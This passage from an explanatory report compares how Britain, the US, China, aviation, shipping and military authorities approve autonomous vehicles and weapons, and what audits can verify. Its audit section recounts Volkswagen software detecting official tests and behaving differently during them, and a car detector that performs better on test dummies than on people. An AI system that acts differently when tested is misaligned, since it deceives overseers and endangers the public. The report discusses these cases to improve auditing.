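The Act divides responsibility between two kinds of company. The authorised self-driving entity, which may be the manufacturer or a software developer, puts the vehicle forward for authorisation and must ensure that it continues to pass the test. This entity must be of good repute and able to pay for its obligations. If a vehicle makes journeys with nobody aboard who could take over, a licensed operator must also oversee it and respond to problems such as breakdowns. A person aboard who can take over is generally immune from prosecution for how the vehicle drives itself, but remains responsible for matters such as insurance.

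The self-driving entity is responsible if a detector regularly misses wheelchair users, and the operator is probably responsible if a taxi goes out with worn tyres. Responsibility in the case of the Austin school bus would be harder to assign. Under the British scheme, the operator would seem responsible for the remote assistant who gave the wrong answer, but the self-driving entity designed a car that let this answer override its own correct detection. One company may hold both roles, which avoids the dispute. If two companies hold them, the authority needs to settle such cases in the conditions of the authorisation and the licence.

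The government plans to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027. Until then it can allow pilot services under a separate permit scheme for passenger vehicles.

### Self-certification and state permits in the United States

American manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and NHTSA does not approve models before sale. It can test vehicles, investigate defects and order recalls. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), no federal safety rule for automated driving systems was in force as of May 2026. A manufacturer can therefore truthfully certify a driverless car without giving NHTSA any evidence that it recognises pedestrians or obeys traffic lights.

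Some existing standards are obstacles to automated vehicles. The standard for car brakes is written for cars with a foot pedal, which a car without a driver's seat does not need. NHTSA proposed in 2026 to adapt this standard and the one on gear selection to automated vehicles, but *Compliance Evidence in the Automotive Supply Chain* reports that both changes were still proposals in early July. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in Congress in February, would extend the agency's authority over automated vehicles and replace many of the states' separate rules.

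Until Congress acts, the main check before deployment is a state permit, and states differ widely. California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one, and deployment. To carry paying passengers, a company also needs permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission. A 2025 Texas law requires authorisation for commercial driverless operation, but the state grants it largely on the company's own statements, for instance that the vehicle can obey traffic law and stop safely if its system fails.

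A permit is useful mainly because a state can take it away. California suspended Cruise's within about three weeks of one of its cars dragging a pedestrian, and later barred Waymo from its freeways, without having to prove that either company had violated a federal standard. However, the same software may continue to drive in the next state. The American approach also let companies begin service before anyone had settled how safe their cars had to be. This has produced most of the public crash data on driverless cars, but people on those streets bore the risk.

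### China's mandatory standard

According to GlobalAutoRegs, China published its planned mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, on 30 July 2026, covering cars, buses and lorries with Level 3 or Level 4 systems. It applies to new types of vehicle from 1 July 2027 and to all types from 1 July 2028. If the person in a Level 3 vehicle fails to take over when asked, the system must bring the vehicle to a safe stop by itself and be able to change lanes to do so.

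China's representative told the UN working party that the country's rules build on the UN draft but add more detailed provisions. More detailed rules give the authorities firmer grounds for rejecting a vehicle and make two assessors more likely to reach the same result. They can also create new problems, as the requirement to change lanes shows. Moving to the side of the road is usually safer than stopping in a fast lane, but Cruise's car dragged a pedestrian because it tried to get out of traffic. A manufacturer that implements the lane change must still work out when the car should stay where it is.

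The four systems differ most in what happens before launch:

| | Who has to prove safety | What they have to show | Who checks before launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Manufacturer | No unreasonable risk, and at least the safety of a competent and careful driver | Approval authority or a technical service it appoints |
| Britain | Authorised self-driving entity | The vehicle drives itself safely and legally | Government, after technical approval |
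| United States, federal rules | Manufacturer | Compliance with standards that do not cover automated driving as a whole | Nobody outside the company |
| China, from July 2027 | Manufacturer | Compliance with GB 44721 | Government, when it admits the vehicle to the market |

### Aircraft, ships and weapons

Aviation authorities approve each aircraft design before it enters service, but their software standards rely on engineers being able to trace every requirement to the code, which they cannot do for a trained network. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency has therefore developed the idea of learning assurance, which adds checks on the training data, training process and trained model to the usual checks on the finished software. Its guidance began with systems that assist pilots or work alongside them, and leaves systems that decide alone for later. The FAA's 2024 roadmap distinguishes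 models whose training has finished from those that continue to learn in service, and favours starting with less critical uses. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have been writing a joint process for certifying learned components.

The International Maritime Organization has planned a voluntary code for autonomous cargo ships, scheduled for adoption in May 2026, and a mandatory one that would take effect in January 2032. Governments are supposed to gain experience with real ships in the years between. Each ship has an operational envelope, similar to a car's operational design domain, and a human master remains responsible for the ship, even from ashore. The country where the ship is registered must approve it, often relying on a classification society, a private body that inspects ships for a fee. Shipowners can choose where to register, so a strict country may lose ships to a more lenient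 one.

The US Defense Department both buys and approves its own weapons. Its Directive 3000.09, revised in 2023, requires that autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive leaves "appropriate" to be judged case by case and does not require a person to approve each attack. A weapon must go through verification, validation and realistic operational tests, and go through them again if machine learning changes how it operates. Senior officials review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use, though the directive exempts some defensive systems and allows waivers for urgent military need. An enemy will try to deceive the weapon in ways that the testers did not foresee, so good results on a test range may predict its performance in use less reliably than similar results would for a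 car. The results are usually secret, so outsiders cannot examine them.

### What an audit can establish

An assessor can check some facts quite reliably without knowing the system as well as its developers do. These include whether a safety manager has the power to stop a launch, whether the company has dealt with the hazards it listed, and whether the software it tested is the software it sells. An auditor at Uber who asked how often anyone watched the recordings of the safety drivers might have discovered the problem before the crash in Tempe.

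Random checks can also expose errors in the records. Suppose a developer submits the results of 10,000 test scenarios, and 20 of the recorded passes were failures. If the assessor re-examines 500 scenarios at random, the chance of finding at least one of the 20 is about 64 per cent. With 1,500, it rises to 96 per cent. But even re-examining all 10,000 would not reveal dangerous scenarios that the developer never thought of. To find those, the assessor would have to know what is missing, and the people most likely to know usually work for the developer.

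Using the developer's tools creates a similar dependence. If an assessor reruns the tests in the developer's simulator, matching results show that the developer reported the original results honestly, but the simulator may still model wet roads incorrectly.

Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars whose software detected the official emissions test and reduced pollution properly only during the test. The cars passed approval, and the deception came to light after researchers at West Virginia University measured emissions on ordinary roads. European authorities must now also test samples of cars already in production. But checking that production cars match the approved type does not reveal a danger in the type itself. A driverless car could also perform better in tests than on the road without anyone cheating, because its detector may have learned to recognise the dummies on the usual test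 tracks better than it recognises people.

The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the 737 MAX certification work on its behalf. An early safety assessment described MCAS as moving the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. Boeing later raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, but some of the FAA staff involved did not learn of the change. Because the FAA had delegated so much, it was poorly placed to notice that its information was out of date.

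Regulators cannot hire enough experts, and engineers who work on a system every day understand it best. These are the usual reasons given for delegation, but neither requires the developer to choose the evidence. An authority can wait until the developer has finalised the software and then choose its own test scenarios. It can demand raw sensor logs instead of summaries, and have another laboratory analyse a sample. It can also pay assessors from an industry-wide levy, so that none of them depends on pleasing one client. These measures cost money and delay launches, and developers will worry about their trade secrets.

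Penalties for dishonesty also help. The British Act makes it a crime for a company to give false safety information or withhold what it should have disclosed, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously injured. That gives employees a strong reason not to let a video "speak for itself". But a company can't disclose dangers it has overlooked, so authorities also need information from other sources, such as police reports, insurance claims and other companies' recalls. After Waymo's recalls over closed freeway lanes, for example, an authority could test every other company's cars at a closed lane before allowing them on a freeway.
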